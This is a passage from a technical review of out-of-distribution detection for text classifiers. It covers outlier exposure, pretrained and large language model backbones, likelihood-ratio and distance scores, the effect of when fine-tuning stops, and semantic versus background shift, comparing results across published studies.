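Two studies trained the same transformers with and without a uniform target, although neither used auxiliary text from another source. In *kFolden*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) used the ID classes as outliers. For a task with k classes, they trained k copies of the classifier, each with a different class left out. Each copy learned to classify texts from the other k − 1 classes and to give uniform predictions on texts from the left-out class. At test time, the method averages the copies' predictions, counting the probability of each copy's left-out class as zero.

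With four classes and ideal copies, three copies give an ID text's correct class a probability of 1 and the copy that lacks the class gives it 0, so the text's MSP is 0.75. If all four copies give uniform predictions on an OOD text, each class gets a probability of 0.25.

Averaging several classifiers can improve detection even without uniform targets, so Li and colleagues also averaged k ordinary RoBERTa classifiers. This control separates the effect of the uniform target from that of averaging. The table gives AUROCs for three tests on topics absent from training. The ConvNet used GloVe vectors.

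| ID data and held-out topics | One ConvNet | One RoBERTa | k RoBERTas, averaged | k RoBERTas with uniform targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Reuters topics; three others | 64.8% | 67.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| AG News; similar news topics | 62.9% | 65.5% | 65.8% | 66.3% |
| AG News; more distinct topics | 79.6% | 82.5% | 82.9% | 83.6% |

The uniform target added only 0.4 to 0.8 points over the averaged control. This is weak evidence against outlier exposure itself, because four to seven known topics offer much less variety than a large collection of outside text. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2018 that an image classifier exposed to 30 outlier classes detected outliers better than one exposed to ten.

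The backbone also made little difference here. RoBERTa beat the ConvNet by less than three points on all three tests, compared with 16 points in the 2020 study when the OOD texts came from other sources. The large benefit of pretraining seen with SST-2 may therefore depend partly on using OOD texts from entirely different collections.

In *MASKER*, Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) made outliers by deleting words from the training texts. They were concerned that a classifier can rely on a few keywords and so assign a sentence about eating an apple to a class about the company Apple. They kept each text's keywords, deleted the other words with a probability of 90%, and trained the classifier to give a uniform prediction on what remained. They also hid keywords and trained the network to recover them from context.

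Their ablation, which adds the parts of the method one at a time, used BERT on Amazon product reviews, with a quarter of the 50 product classes as ID and the rest as OOD. An ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 78.5%, and a variant that scores each class separately reached 80.6%. Adding only the uniform target to that variant raised AUROC by about two points, to 82.6%. These last two scores had standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.5 points over five trials. The full method reached 85.5%.

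With 20 Newsgroups as ID data and five outside sources as OOD data, the full method raised average AUROC from 88.8% to 95.0% for BERT and from 91.4% to 94.0% for RoBERTa. The backbone with the weaker baseline gained more, as one would expect if pretraining and extra training solve part of the same problem. But these figures don't isolate the effect of the uniform target, because the full method also changes the classifier and adds keyword recovery.

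A more direct test of outliers with a pretrained transformer comes from image research. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that a handful of known outliers can significantly improve detection after fine-tuning. In its illustration, however, the exposed outliers and the OOD test class both came from CIFAR-10. This is an easier test than outlier exposure as defined in 2018, which keeps the exposed outliers separate from the OOD test data.

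### Why pretraining might help

The transformers were also the most accurate classifiers, but Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea that accuracy alone explains their better detection "flawed". They cite earlier work in which higher accuracy did not reliably improve OOD detection for images. Their own results support this view. Among the classifiers without a pretrained transformer, the LSTM with word2vec had the highest accuracy (87.5%) but the lowest AUROC (49.3%).

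Another possible explanation is the amount and variety of the pretraining text. More varied training data improves OOD detection for images, and GloVe vectors gave better detection than word2vec with all three kinds of network. But according to the 2020 paper, BERT was pretrained on roughly 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and GloVe on about 840 billion, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. RoBERTa's results are also evidence against this explanation, because RoBERTa was pretrained on more data than BERT but was not clearly better at detection.

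A third possible explanation is self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite image experiments in which it greatly improved OOD detection, but they caution that language models are not automatically good detectors, since earlier ones had not always detected OOD text well. The 2020 experiment does not show which of these explanations is right, because BERT differs from a GloVe classifier in its architecture, its pretraining task and the share of the network that is pretrained, as well as in its data. Testing a transformer of the same size trained only on SST-2 would have helped to separate the effects of architecture and pretraining.

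The pretraining data also complicates the comparison with outlier exposure. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, and the 2018 experiment used outliers from the same two kinds of source. A BERT classifier without outlier exposure has therefore already trained on a lot of text resembling those outliers, although that training did not push its sentiment predictions towards uniform.

Pretraining does not guarantee that MSP will work. *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers* (2023) reports AUROCs ranging from 56.3% to 96.4% for MSP with BERT on six benchmarks.

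### Large language models as backbones

Large language models continue the move towards bigger pretrained backbones, but most predict the next token and have no classification layer. To compute an MSP, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, placed each text in a simple template and used the model's predictions for only the first token of each class name, such as the opening letters of "positive" or "negative".

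They tested the LLaMA models of 2023, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, both frozen and after fine-tuning to generate the class name. SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups each served as ID data, with texts from other datasets as OOD data. For the banking and travel requests, they treated half of each domain's intents as ID and the rest as OOD.

| ID data | Frozen LLaMA-7B, MSP | Fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, MSP | Fine-tuned RoBERTa, MSP |
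|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.5% | 94.7% | 88.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 44.1% | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Banking requests | 72.0% | 93.6% | 67.0% |
| Travel requests | 58.4% | 94.2% | Not reported |

A frozen model often fails to produce the class names, so its MSP is a poor measure of how familiar a text is. Larger models were not reliably better. From LLaMA-7B to LLaMA-65B, AUROC fell from 90.5% to 77.6% on SST-2 but rose from 72.0% to 82.3% on banking requests. Frozen OPT-6.7B, which is about the same size as LLaMA-7B, had an AUROC of only 41.3% on SST-2. Storing LLaMA-7B's weights as 8-bit integers lowered its AUROC on SST-2 from 90.5% to 87.4%.

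Fine-tuning made the models' scores much more similar. On the banking requests, MSP reached 91.5% with OPT-6.7B, 93.6% with LLaMA-7B and 94.4% with LLaMA2-7B.

The backbone may not account for all of LLaMA's 27-point advantage over RoBERTa on banking requests. LLaMA learned to generate class names, while the usual procedure for RoBERTa trains a classification layer. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA with a classification layer instead, every detection score they tried did worse on SST-2. RoBERTa's figures on SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups come from an earlier paper by another group, so those two comparisons have the same weakness as the one between the GRU and BERT.

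Liu and colleagues report a "FAR@95" of 29.8% for fine-tuned LLaMA on SST-2, which cannot be compared with the 30.5% for BERT Large in the 2020 study. They treat OOD as the negative class, so their figure is the share of outliers missed when 95% of in-distribution examples are accepted. The 2020 study measures the share of in-distribution examples wrongly flagged when 95% of outliers are detected.

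In the LLaMA study, large language models were effective OOD detectors without fine-tuning when the scores were based on distances between text representations and the OOD texts came from other datasets. MSP was not effective without fine-tuning, and on unseen banking and travel intents even the distance scores were clearly weaker for all but the largest model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) leaves out these limits when it summarises the study as showing that large language models are effective OOD detectors without fine-tuning.

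### Comparing a language model with its fine-tuned copy

A language model can also score a text without any classes, because it assigns a probability to the text itself. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compared that probability before and after fine-tuning on ID text:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

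Fine-tuning should raise the probability of ID texts much more than that of OOD texts, so a high ratio of base to fine-tuned probability suggests that a text is OOD. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on its customers' requests. A long request about a transfer might have a log probability of −50 under the base model and −35 after fine-tuning, which gives a log ratio of −15. A short question about football might have −10 and −12, which gives +2. The football question therefore ranks as more likely to be OOD. Ranking by the fine-tuned model's probability alone would reverse this order, because short texts tend to have higher probabilities than long ones.

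In one extreme case, with 20 Newsgroups as ID data and the much shorter sentences of SST-2 as OOD data, Llama 2's probability alone had an AUROC of 0.8%, while the ratio reached 100.0%.

The ratio's ranking also changed with the backbone. In 2022, Jin and colleagues tried it with GPT-2 and found it worse than their own method. Zhang and colleagues used the much larger Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and found the ratio better than Jin's method by 0.4 to 3 points on three intent datasets. They attribute the reversal to scale, but they did not report the ratio with GPT-2 on the same data splits. Moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters made almost no difference. On the dataset with the most intents, a method that used the intent labels did considerably better than the ratio.

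The method relies on OOD texts being ordinary language, which the base model handles well, but spam messages often contain deliberate misspellings. On a collection of text messages, with no spam used in training, the ratio from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 86.6%, compared with 96.0% for probability alone.

The ratio worked poorly on short questions. Zhang and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics and tried to separate mathematics problems from general reading-comprehension questions. The ratio computed on the question had an AUROC of only 21.4%. When they let the model generate an answer and computed the ratio for the answer given the question, AUROC rose to 73.9%. With a model fine-tuned on legal text, the same method gave only 39.2%, while a ratio computed on the answer alone reached 90.8%. A developer would therefore need to choose the version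 of the score for each fine-tuned model, which is hard without examples of the questions the detector is supposed to catch.

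## Changing when training stops

Fine-tuning can last one epoch or several dozen, and the number of epochs affects OOD detection as well as accuracy. Uppaal and colleagues measured this in 2023 by testing RoBERTa classifiers after each of ten epochs.

They fine-tuned the base version of RoBERTa with three training objectives. Cross-entropy is the ordinary classification loss. Task-adaptive pretraining trains the model to predict hidden words in the ID texts for three epochs, then switches to cross-entropy. Supervised contrastive learning adds a loss that moves texts of the same class closer together in the backbone's features and texts of different classes further apart. For each classifier, they computed MSP, the energy score and two scores that measure distances between texts without using the classification layer.

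### Two distance scores

Distance scores use the backbone's output for a text x, its embedding h(x), as the coordinates of a point. They rely on the assumption that ID texts lie close to one another and OOD texts lie further away.

The nearest-neighbour score rescales every embedding to length one, which gives z, and measures how far the test text is from its k-th nearest neighbour zₖ among the ID texts:

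S_kNN(x) = ‖z − zₖ‖

Uppaal and colleagues got the best results with k = 1, the distance to the single closest ID text.

The Mahalanobis score compares the text with the centre of each class. If μ_c is the average embedding of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the ID embeddings vary in each direction, the score is:

S_Maha(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to directions in which ID texts hardly vary. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates that vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A text two units from the class centre scores 2²/4 = 1 if it lies along the first coordinate and 2²/0.25 = 16 if it lies along the second.

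Both scores work on a frozen (not fine-tuned) backbone, but they still need a reference set of ID texts. This version of the Mahalanobis score also needs those texts' class labels.

### Ten epochs of fine-tuning

The table shows the cross-entropy runs on three pairs of datasets. In the last pair, some classes of a news dataset, NewsCategory, are ID and the rest are OOD. All figures except accuracy are AUROCs. MSP has no frozen value because it needs a trained classification layer.

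| ID and OOD data | Measure | Frozen | Epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups; RTE | Accuracy | – | 79.1% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| | MSP | – | 75.7% | 80.8% | 83.3% |
| | Nearest neighbour | 100.0% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| | Mahalanobis | 100.0% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| IMDB; SST-2 | Accuracy | – | 93.8% | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| | MSP | – | 69.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| | Nearest neighbour | 96.7% | 89.4% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
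| | Mahalanobis | 99.6% | 95.1% | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| News classes; other news classes | Accuracy | – | 74.5% | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| | MSP | – | 73.9% | 79.4% | 84.4% |
| | Nearest neighbour | 81.6% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| | Mahalanobis | 55.0% | 82.9% | 87.2% | 88.7% |

When the OOD texts came from another dataset, the distance scores were nearly perfect before fine-tuning and declined during it. With 20 Newsgroups and RTE, the decline was largest for task-adaptive pretraining. Between the end of the first epoch and the end of the tenth, its Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 95.5% to 91.9%, while its accuracy rose from 80.7% to 86.1%.

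On the held-out news classes, the frozen Mahalanobis score was barely better than guessing, at 55.0%. Fine-tuning raised it to 87.7% in the contrastive run. The main results table also gives 87.7% for cross-entropy, but the epoch-by-epoch table gives 88.7%. The contrastive and cross-entropy rows of the main table have identical figures, so one is probably a copy of the other.

Uppaal and colleagues explain both results by the shape of the embeddings. A frozen RoBERTa places a whole dataset in one tight cluster, with the centres of the newsgroup classes only about 1.5 degrees apart. Another dataset forms its own cluster and is easy to tell apart, but unseen news classes fall inside the same cluster as known ones. One epoch of fine-tuning increases the angle between newsgroup class centres to about 90 degrees. Texts from other datasets can then land in the gaps between classes, while unseen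 news classes become easier to separate from known ones.

MSP changed differently over training than the distance scores did. Its AUROC was higher after ten epochs than after one with all three objectives on all three dataset pairs. The rise was uneven. With task-adaptive pretraining on 20 Newsgroups and RTE, AUROC peaked at 82.3% after three epochs and ended at 80.7%. The size of the improvement also depends on the metric. In the cross-entropy run on the same pair, MSP's AUROC rose by 7.6 points between the first and last epochs, but the share of outliers it missed at 95% acceptance fell only from 68.7% to 68.4%.

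These figures come from single runs, so one-point differences between neighbouring epochs may be noise. Uppaal and colleagues also report three-run averages for two dataset pairs and conclude that the results are stable. But those averages match the single-run results to the third decimal in every column, which would be very unlikely if the runs had used different seeds.

### Why MSP can change when accuracy does not

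After epochs 1, 4, 7 and 8, the IMDB classifier had the same accuracy, 93.8%. Its MSP AUROCs at those points were 69.9%, 73.5%, 74.5% and 78.4%. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, while MSP also depends on how far it is above the others.

In the bank chatbot example, the joint-account request had logits of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 and an MSP of 0.61. If more training doubled them to 4, 2, 1 and −2, the prediction would still be "transfers", but MSP would rise to 0.84. A threshold of 0.7 would no longer flag the request. Cross-entropy encourages this growth. If a text with the same logits really is about a transfer, doubling them cuts the loss from 0.49 to 0.17, even though the prediction was already correct.

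A general rise in MSP affects AUROC only if it changes the order of the texts. With more than two classes, scaling the logits can change that order. Suppose an ID message about both a transfer and a balance has logits of 1, 0, −5 and −5, and an unsupported request has logits of 1.6, 0, 0 and 0. Their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.62, so the detector ranks them correctly. Doubling the logits raises the MSPs to 0.88 and 0.89, which reverses the order. The unsupported request's MSP rises more because its other three logits are each 1.6 below the top one, while the ID message's second-highest logit is only 1 below, and scaling shrinks a class's probability relative to the top class faster when the gap is larger.

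With two classes, MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits, so scaling every gap by the same factor leaves AUROC unchanged. The changes on IMDB must therefore have come from gaps that grew unevenly. If an ID review's gap grows from 2 to 6 while an OOD review's grows from 2.5 to 4, the ID review now has the higher MSP and detection improves, although neither predicted label has changed.

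### Three rules, three models

A run of ten epochs produces ten models, and a researcher has to choose one to test. Some researchers fix the number of epochs in advance, as *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) does by using 45 for every RoBERTa classifier. Researchers also commonly keep the model with the best accuracy on ID validation data. A researcher with OOD validation texts could instead keep the model that detects them best.

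The cross-entropy run on 20 Newsgroups and RTE shows how much the choice can matter. This example uses the published test figures in place of validation figures and treats RTE as the OOD validation set.

| Stopping rule | Epoch chosen | Accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at ten epochs | 10 | 85.8% | 83.3% | 94.5% |
| Best ID accuracy | 8 | 85.9% | 82.9% | 94.5% |
| Best MSP AUROC on OOD data | 9 | 85.8% | 84.1% | 94.6% |
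| Best Mahalanobis AUROC on OOD data | 1 | 79.1% | 75.7% | 96.1% |

The Mahalanobis score's lead over MSP is about 20 points after epoch 1 and 10.5 points after epoch 9. Stopping early could therefore nearly double the apparent advantage of a newly proposed distance score, without any change to either scoring method. If each method were evaluated at its own best epoch, the lead would be 12 points, but the two methods would rely on different classifiers with different accuracies.

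Choosing the stopping epoch on OOD data requires examples of the texts the detector should catch, which neither of the other rules needs. If those examples resemble the test texts, the epoch is chosen using information about the test, even though the model does not train on any OOD text. A fixed number of epochs can hide the same advantage if the researchers chose it after looking at earlier OOD results.

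Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping as a compromise between accuracy and distance-based detection. But early stopping is usually based on ID accuracy, which was still improving well after the Mahalanobis score had peaked, so it would not have provided that compromise here. Choosing epoch 1 would have required OOD examples, or prior knowledge that the outliers would come from another source. On the held-out news classes, stopping after one epoch would have left the Mahalanobis score almost six points lower and MSP more than ten points lower.

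The rule for choosing a checkpoint can also include part of a new method. In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) trained for ten epochs but chose which model to save by both contrastive loss and classification performance on ID validation data. They report an average MSP AUROC of 94.6% for an ordinary classifier trained on 20 Newsgroups, compared with the 83.3% that Uppaal and colleagues found on RTE. The two experiments also differ in RoBERTa size, batch size, newsgroup data split and OOD sources, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the stopping rule.

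*TopoTuner* (2026) measures how far a language model's weights have moved and stops training once they settle, without using validation scores. With LLaMA, the method indicates that training on SST-2 or IMDB can stop after the second epoch. The experiment covered accuracy and training time, not OOD detection. In the RoBERTa cross-entropy run on IMDB, epoch 2 had the lowest MSP AUROC of all ten epochs (67.7%) and the second-highest Mahalanobis AUROC (94.7%). A rule that saves time without reducing accuracy could therefore help one detector and harm another.

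### Separating outlier exposure from extra training

Outlier exposure often adds training to a finished classifier. The 2018 experiment added two epochs without a control for the added training. The RoBERTa runs show the effect of extra training alone over the same epochs, 5 to 7. With cross-entropy, MSP's AUROC rose by 2.4 points on 20 Newsgroups and RTE, 2.6 on IMDB and SST-2, and 2.7 on the held-out news classes. Across all three objectives, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 4.2. These changes are far smaller than the 2018 gains, but large enough to account for an improvement of two or three points in a study that doesn't match training time.

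A matched control would separate the two effects by continuing the same saved classifier in two ways:

| Classifier | Training on ID texts | Outlier term |
|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 5 epochs | None |
| Continued baseline | The same 5 epochs, then 2 more | λ = 0 |
| Exposed classifier | The same 5 epochs, then 2 more | λ = 1 |

The difference between the exposed classifier and the continued baseline measures the effect of the outliers, while the gap between the continued and original baselines measures the effect of more training. If MSP had an AUROC of 81% originally, 83% after two more ordinary epochs and 88% after two epochs with outliers, the usual comparison would show a gain of seven points from outlier exposure. Only five of those points would come from the outliers.

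Both continued runs need the same ID batches, number of updates and learning rate. Many fine-tuning schedules, including the one Zhou and colleagues used, reduce the learning rate to zero by the end. Anyone who adds outliers to a finished classifier must therefore raise it again, and that alone can change the logits. Both runs also need the same stopping rule, because picking the exposed classifier by its OOD validation score and the baseline by its accuracy would reintroduce the advantage that the control is meant to remove.

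Leaving out the control can also understate the benefit of outlier exposure. If the detector uses Mahalanobis distance and the OOD texts come from another dataset, further training may lower its AUROC, and part of the benefit of the outliers would offset that loss.

### What a frozen backbone detects

A near-perfect score without fine-tuning could mean that the backbone detects unfamiliar meaning, or only that the two datasets differ in length or format. Chen, Yang and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023). IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews only 19, so length alone should separate most of them.

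While fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2, Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested whether its embeddings could still be used to predict a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As sentiment accuracy rose, performance on both tests fell, and so did detection of IMDB reviews. This suggests that the detector had relied on such features, but doesn't prove it, because fine-tuning changes many properties of the embeddings at once.

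They also compared scores across eight benchmarks, with five seeds each. In four, the OOD texts had the same labels as the ID texts but came from another source. In the other four, the OOD texts came from unseen classes. The table gives the average share of outliers missed when 95% of ID texts are accepted.

| Score | Same labels, another source | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP after fine-tuning | 88.9% | 56.9% |
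| Mahalanobis, frozen backbone | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis after fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Average of the two Mahalanobis scores | 36.9% | 36.1% |

Chen and colleagues propose the method in the last row. It puts the frozen and fine-tuned scores on a common scale and averages them, so a developer doesn't have to guess which kind of outlier will appear. It requires running both versions of the backbone on every text.

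The frozen result also depends on the backbone. When the sources shared the same labels, the frozen Mahalanobis score missed about 30% of outliers with RoBERTa Base, but 59% with RoBERTa Large and 61% with BERT Base. The "near perfect without fine-tuning" result is therefore specific to certain backbones and datasets.

Length and vocabulary do not explain everything. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained a detector on SST sentences without their labels and tested it on newsgroup posts, image captions and sentence pairs. Mahalanobis distances from all 12 layers of a frozen RoBERTa gave an AUROC of 99.8%, while a detector using weighted word counts reached 78.0%. The embeddings must have carried much more information than word frequencies, though some of it may have concerned format. One of the SST sentences printed in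 the paper has a space before an apostrophe, which was left by the dataset's preparation and which a transformer could detect.

Further evidence comes from the frozen RoBERTa that Uppaal and colleagues tested on 20 Newsgroups. IMDB reviews are long, like many newsgroup posts, and the experiment truncated every text at 256 tokens, so length should have been a weaker cue for detecting reviews than for detecting short captions or questions. The Mahalanobis AUROC on IMDB was still 99.0%, although this was the lowest of the seven OOD sources. Reporting a length-only detector's score alongside each result would show how much of the separation needs a language model.

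Detecting unseen classes within one source is a better test of sensitivity to meaning, because length and format differ less. In the held-out news test, the frozen embeddings gave an AUROC of 81.6% with the nearest-neighbour score but only 55.0% with the Mahalanobis score. The embeddings therefore contained useful information about the new classes that the Mahalanobis score did not capture.

Newer backbones do better on this kind of test. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses a simpler Mahalanobis score, with one centre for all ID texts and no class labels. CLINC150 is a collection of requests to a digital assistant in which the OOD requests match none of the supported intents, so superficial differences should help less there than when the OOD texts come from other collections.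 On CLINC150, the score's AUROC rose from 79.1% with BERT to 90.3% with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. With SST as ID data and other collections as OOD, it fell from 96.5% to 95.1%.

Barkley and colleagues conclude that frozen embeddings can rival or beat fine-tuned ones. But the fine-tuned detectors in their language comparison all use BERT, and the best of them reached 82.1% on CLINC150. The comparison doesn't include a fine-tuned Qwen3, so it cannot show whether further training would help or hurt the newer model.

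*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies frozen embeddings to AI safety by treating harmful prompts as OOD. It cites the 2023 finding that fine-tuning breaks up the clusters of a pretrained model, but its main experiments do not vary how long a backbone trains. Its results are more relevant to the question of easy cues. One version of the detector had an AUROC of 99.4% on OffensEval, a dataset of tweets, but only 58.0% on XSTest, a set of short, plainly worded questions. The harmless prompts came from separate collections of instructions. Tweets resemble those instructions much less than questions do, so the near-perfect score may come partly from detecting the source of the text rather than its harmfulness.

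## Changing the test data: new topics and new writing styles

A news classifier may receive a story on a subject missing from its training data, or a tweet on a subject it was trained on. Many studies count both as OOD, although only the story has no correct label. Arora and colleagues tested two detectors on both kinds of text in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. The detector that did better on new subjects usually did worse on new sources.

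### Semantic and background shift

Arora and colleagues split the features of a text x into two groups:

φ(x) = [φₛ(x); φ_b(x)]

The semantic features φₛ help determine the label, and the background features φ_b do not. For a sentiment classifier, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic features, while "movie" is a background feature. Formally, background features have the same distribution in every class, p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b), while the distribution of semantic features depends on the class.

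Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of the semantic features, φₛ, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Background shift is a change in the distribution of the background features, φ_b, as when a classifier trained on film reviews receives book reviews. Both can happen at once, so Arora and colleagues label each pair of datasets by the more prominent change. They leave out texts meant for a different task because users usually know what a system is for, so image captions given to a sentiment classifier, as in the 2018 and 2020 experiments, belong to neither category.

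Whether a feature is semantic depends on the classifier's labels. "Movie" would be semantic for a classifier that sorts reviews by type of product. In work on images, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Semantic or Covariate?* that the usual definition of semantic shift is ambiguous.

An ideal classifier gives the true probability of each class, which Bayes' rule breaks down as follows:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y) = p(φ_b | y) p(φₛ | y) p(y) ∝ p(φₛ | y) p(y)

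The middle step assumes that the two groups of features are independent within each class. Since p(φ_b | y) is the same for every class, it cancels when the class scores are rescaled to sum to one. MSP is the largest of the resulting probabilities, so it does not depend on the background features.

Suppose half of all reviews are positive, "beautifully" appears in 8% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones, and "movie" appears in 60% of both. Based on these words alone, the probability that a review containing both words is positive is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02), or 80%. If "novel", which appears in 1% of each class, replaces "movie", the probability is still 80%. However, only 0.05% of reviews contain both "beautifully" and "novel", compared with 3% for "beautifully" and "movie". A detector that estimates how probable the text itself is would therefore give the two reviews very different scores.

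Real classifiers only approximate this ideal. When Arora and colleagues replaced RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large, MSP became much better at separating IMDB film reviews from Yelp business reviews. They suspect the larger model's features include some background information.

### Perplexity against MSP on 14 pairs

For MSP, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa Base on the labelled ID texts for three epochs. For the other detector, they fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, a language model of about the same size, on the ID texts without labels for one epoch. Its score was perplexity, which measures how hard the T tokens of a text are to predict:

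PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, perplexity is 20. A high perplexity suggests that a text is OOD. Perplexity averages log probability over tokens, which reduces the effect of text length. Because of that effect, total log probability had an AUROC close to zero when IMDB was the ID dataset and SST-2 was the OOD dataset.

The table gives results for two pairs with semantic shift and 12 with background shift. The last column shows how much the classifier's accuracy changed between ID and OOD test data.

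| ID data | OOD data | Perplexity AUROC | MSP AUROC | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Semantic shift* | | | | |
| 5 news classes | 36 other news classes | 60.2% | 78.9% | – |
| 4 DBPedia classes | 10 other DBPedia classes | 75.4% | 88.8% | – |
| *Background shift* | | | | |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7% | 75.6% | −12.2 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9% | 85.9% | −9.3 |
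| MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | −8.3 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9% | 82.6% | −6.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6% | 61.8% | −5.0 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7% | 56.1% | −4.4 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9% | 66.2% | −1.8 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | −0.1 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4% | 55.5% | +2.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2% | 45.1% | +6.9 |

MSP did better on both pairs with semantic shift, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 with background shift. Perplexity also did better in all 20 comparisons between MNLI genres, such as fiction and government reports. MSP never exceeded 60% in those comparisons.

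The evidence on semantic shift is much thinner, with only two pairs. On DBPedia, perplexity had a lower AUROC than MSP but fewer false alarms at 95% detection. The two detectors also differ in their backbones and in whether they learn from labels, so the experiment compares whole systems, not just scoring methods.

Arora and colleagues varied the size of each shift in two further experiments. In the first, they appended Wikipedia text to some SST-2 reviews and online comments to others, and treated the reviews with comments as OOD. Perplexity separated the two groups better as the added passages grew longer. In the second, they moved news classes from the ID data to the OOD data, which improved detection with MSP. This also left the classifier with fewer classes to learn, so the size of the shift may not be the only cause of the improvement.

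Perplexity does not always detect background shift better than MSP. Arora and colleagues also tested MNLI classifiers on examples that other researchers had designed to expose weaknesses. In one set, the phrase "and true is true" appears five times at the end of the first sentence. Repetition is easy for a language model to predict, so perplexity had an AUROC of only 19.6%. On four of the five such sets with background shift, MSP had the higher AUROC, although it never got above 62%. The exception was a set of sentence pairs built from templates, on which perplexity had an AUROC of 98.3%.

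To estimate the best possible result, Arora and colleagues trained a word-count classifier on both ID and OOD texts. It scored at least 96.7% on all 12 pairs with background shift, so vocabulary alone was enough to tell those datasets apart. On the news classes it scored only 72.0%, less than MSP, so it is not an upper limit. Still, its lower score on the news classes suggests that the new topics differ from the known ones in subtler ways.

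### Reviews that the classifier can still label

SST-2 and IMDB both consist of film reviews, and the SST-2 classifier labelled 92.0% of the IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of its own test reviews. It is therefore not obvious that a detector should flag the IMDB reviews. When SST-2 is the ID dataset and IMDB the OOD dataset, however, detectors are scored on flagging them, and perplexity looks far better than MSP (97.9% against 66.2%).

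Across the 12 pairs with background shift, MSP's AUROC is closely related to how much accuracy the classifier loses. AUROC was at least 75.6% on the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, and at most 67.1% on the other seven. It fell below chance for a classifier trained on RTE and tested on SNLI, which was almost seven points more accurate on SNLI than on RTE. A low AUROC for MSP can therefore mean that the classifier still works on the new texts and its high confidence is justified.

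Flagging such texts can create a lot of unnecessary work. Suppose a company uses the perplexity detector with a threshold that flags 95% of IMDB reviews. It would send 950 of every 1,000 reviews to a person. If the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly, that person would correct 76 labels and find the other 874 already correct.

Arora and colleagues suggest that, when a classifier generalises this well, improving it on the new source may be a better aim than detecting that source. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guerin, Delmas and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should judge a safety monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) provides metrics for this, which count accepting a shifted example as a success if the classifier labels it correctly and as an error otherwise. By that standard, an ideal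 detector would accept the 92% of IMDB reviews that the classifier labels correctly and reject the other 8%.

The choice of standard can also change which methods look best. For images, *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky) reports that several complex detectors do no better than MSP, and sometimes do worse, when the evaluation includes shifts that preserve the labels.

There are still good reasons to flag an unfamiliar source. Researchers can measure the 92% accuracy on IMDB only because the reviews come with labels, which a company's incoming texts do not. The SNLI classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on RTE, although the two datasets pose the same kind of problem. Arora and colleagues argue for caution in fields such as healthcare, where a wrong answer can do serious harm. A flag could also prompt a developer to label a few hundred texts from the new source and check whether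 the classifier still works, instead of sending every text to a person.

### The 2025 objection to the task

Li and colleagues make a broader objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that neither unusual features, which distance scores measure, nor an uncertain prediction, which MSP measures, shows that an input comes from a different distribution. They also argue that better scores and larger models cannot fully solve this problem, because a classifier has no reason to learn features it does not need to distinguish its known classes.

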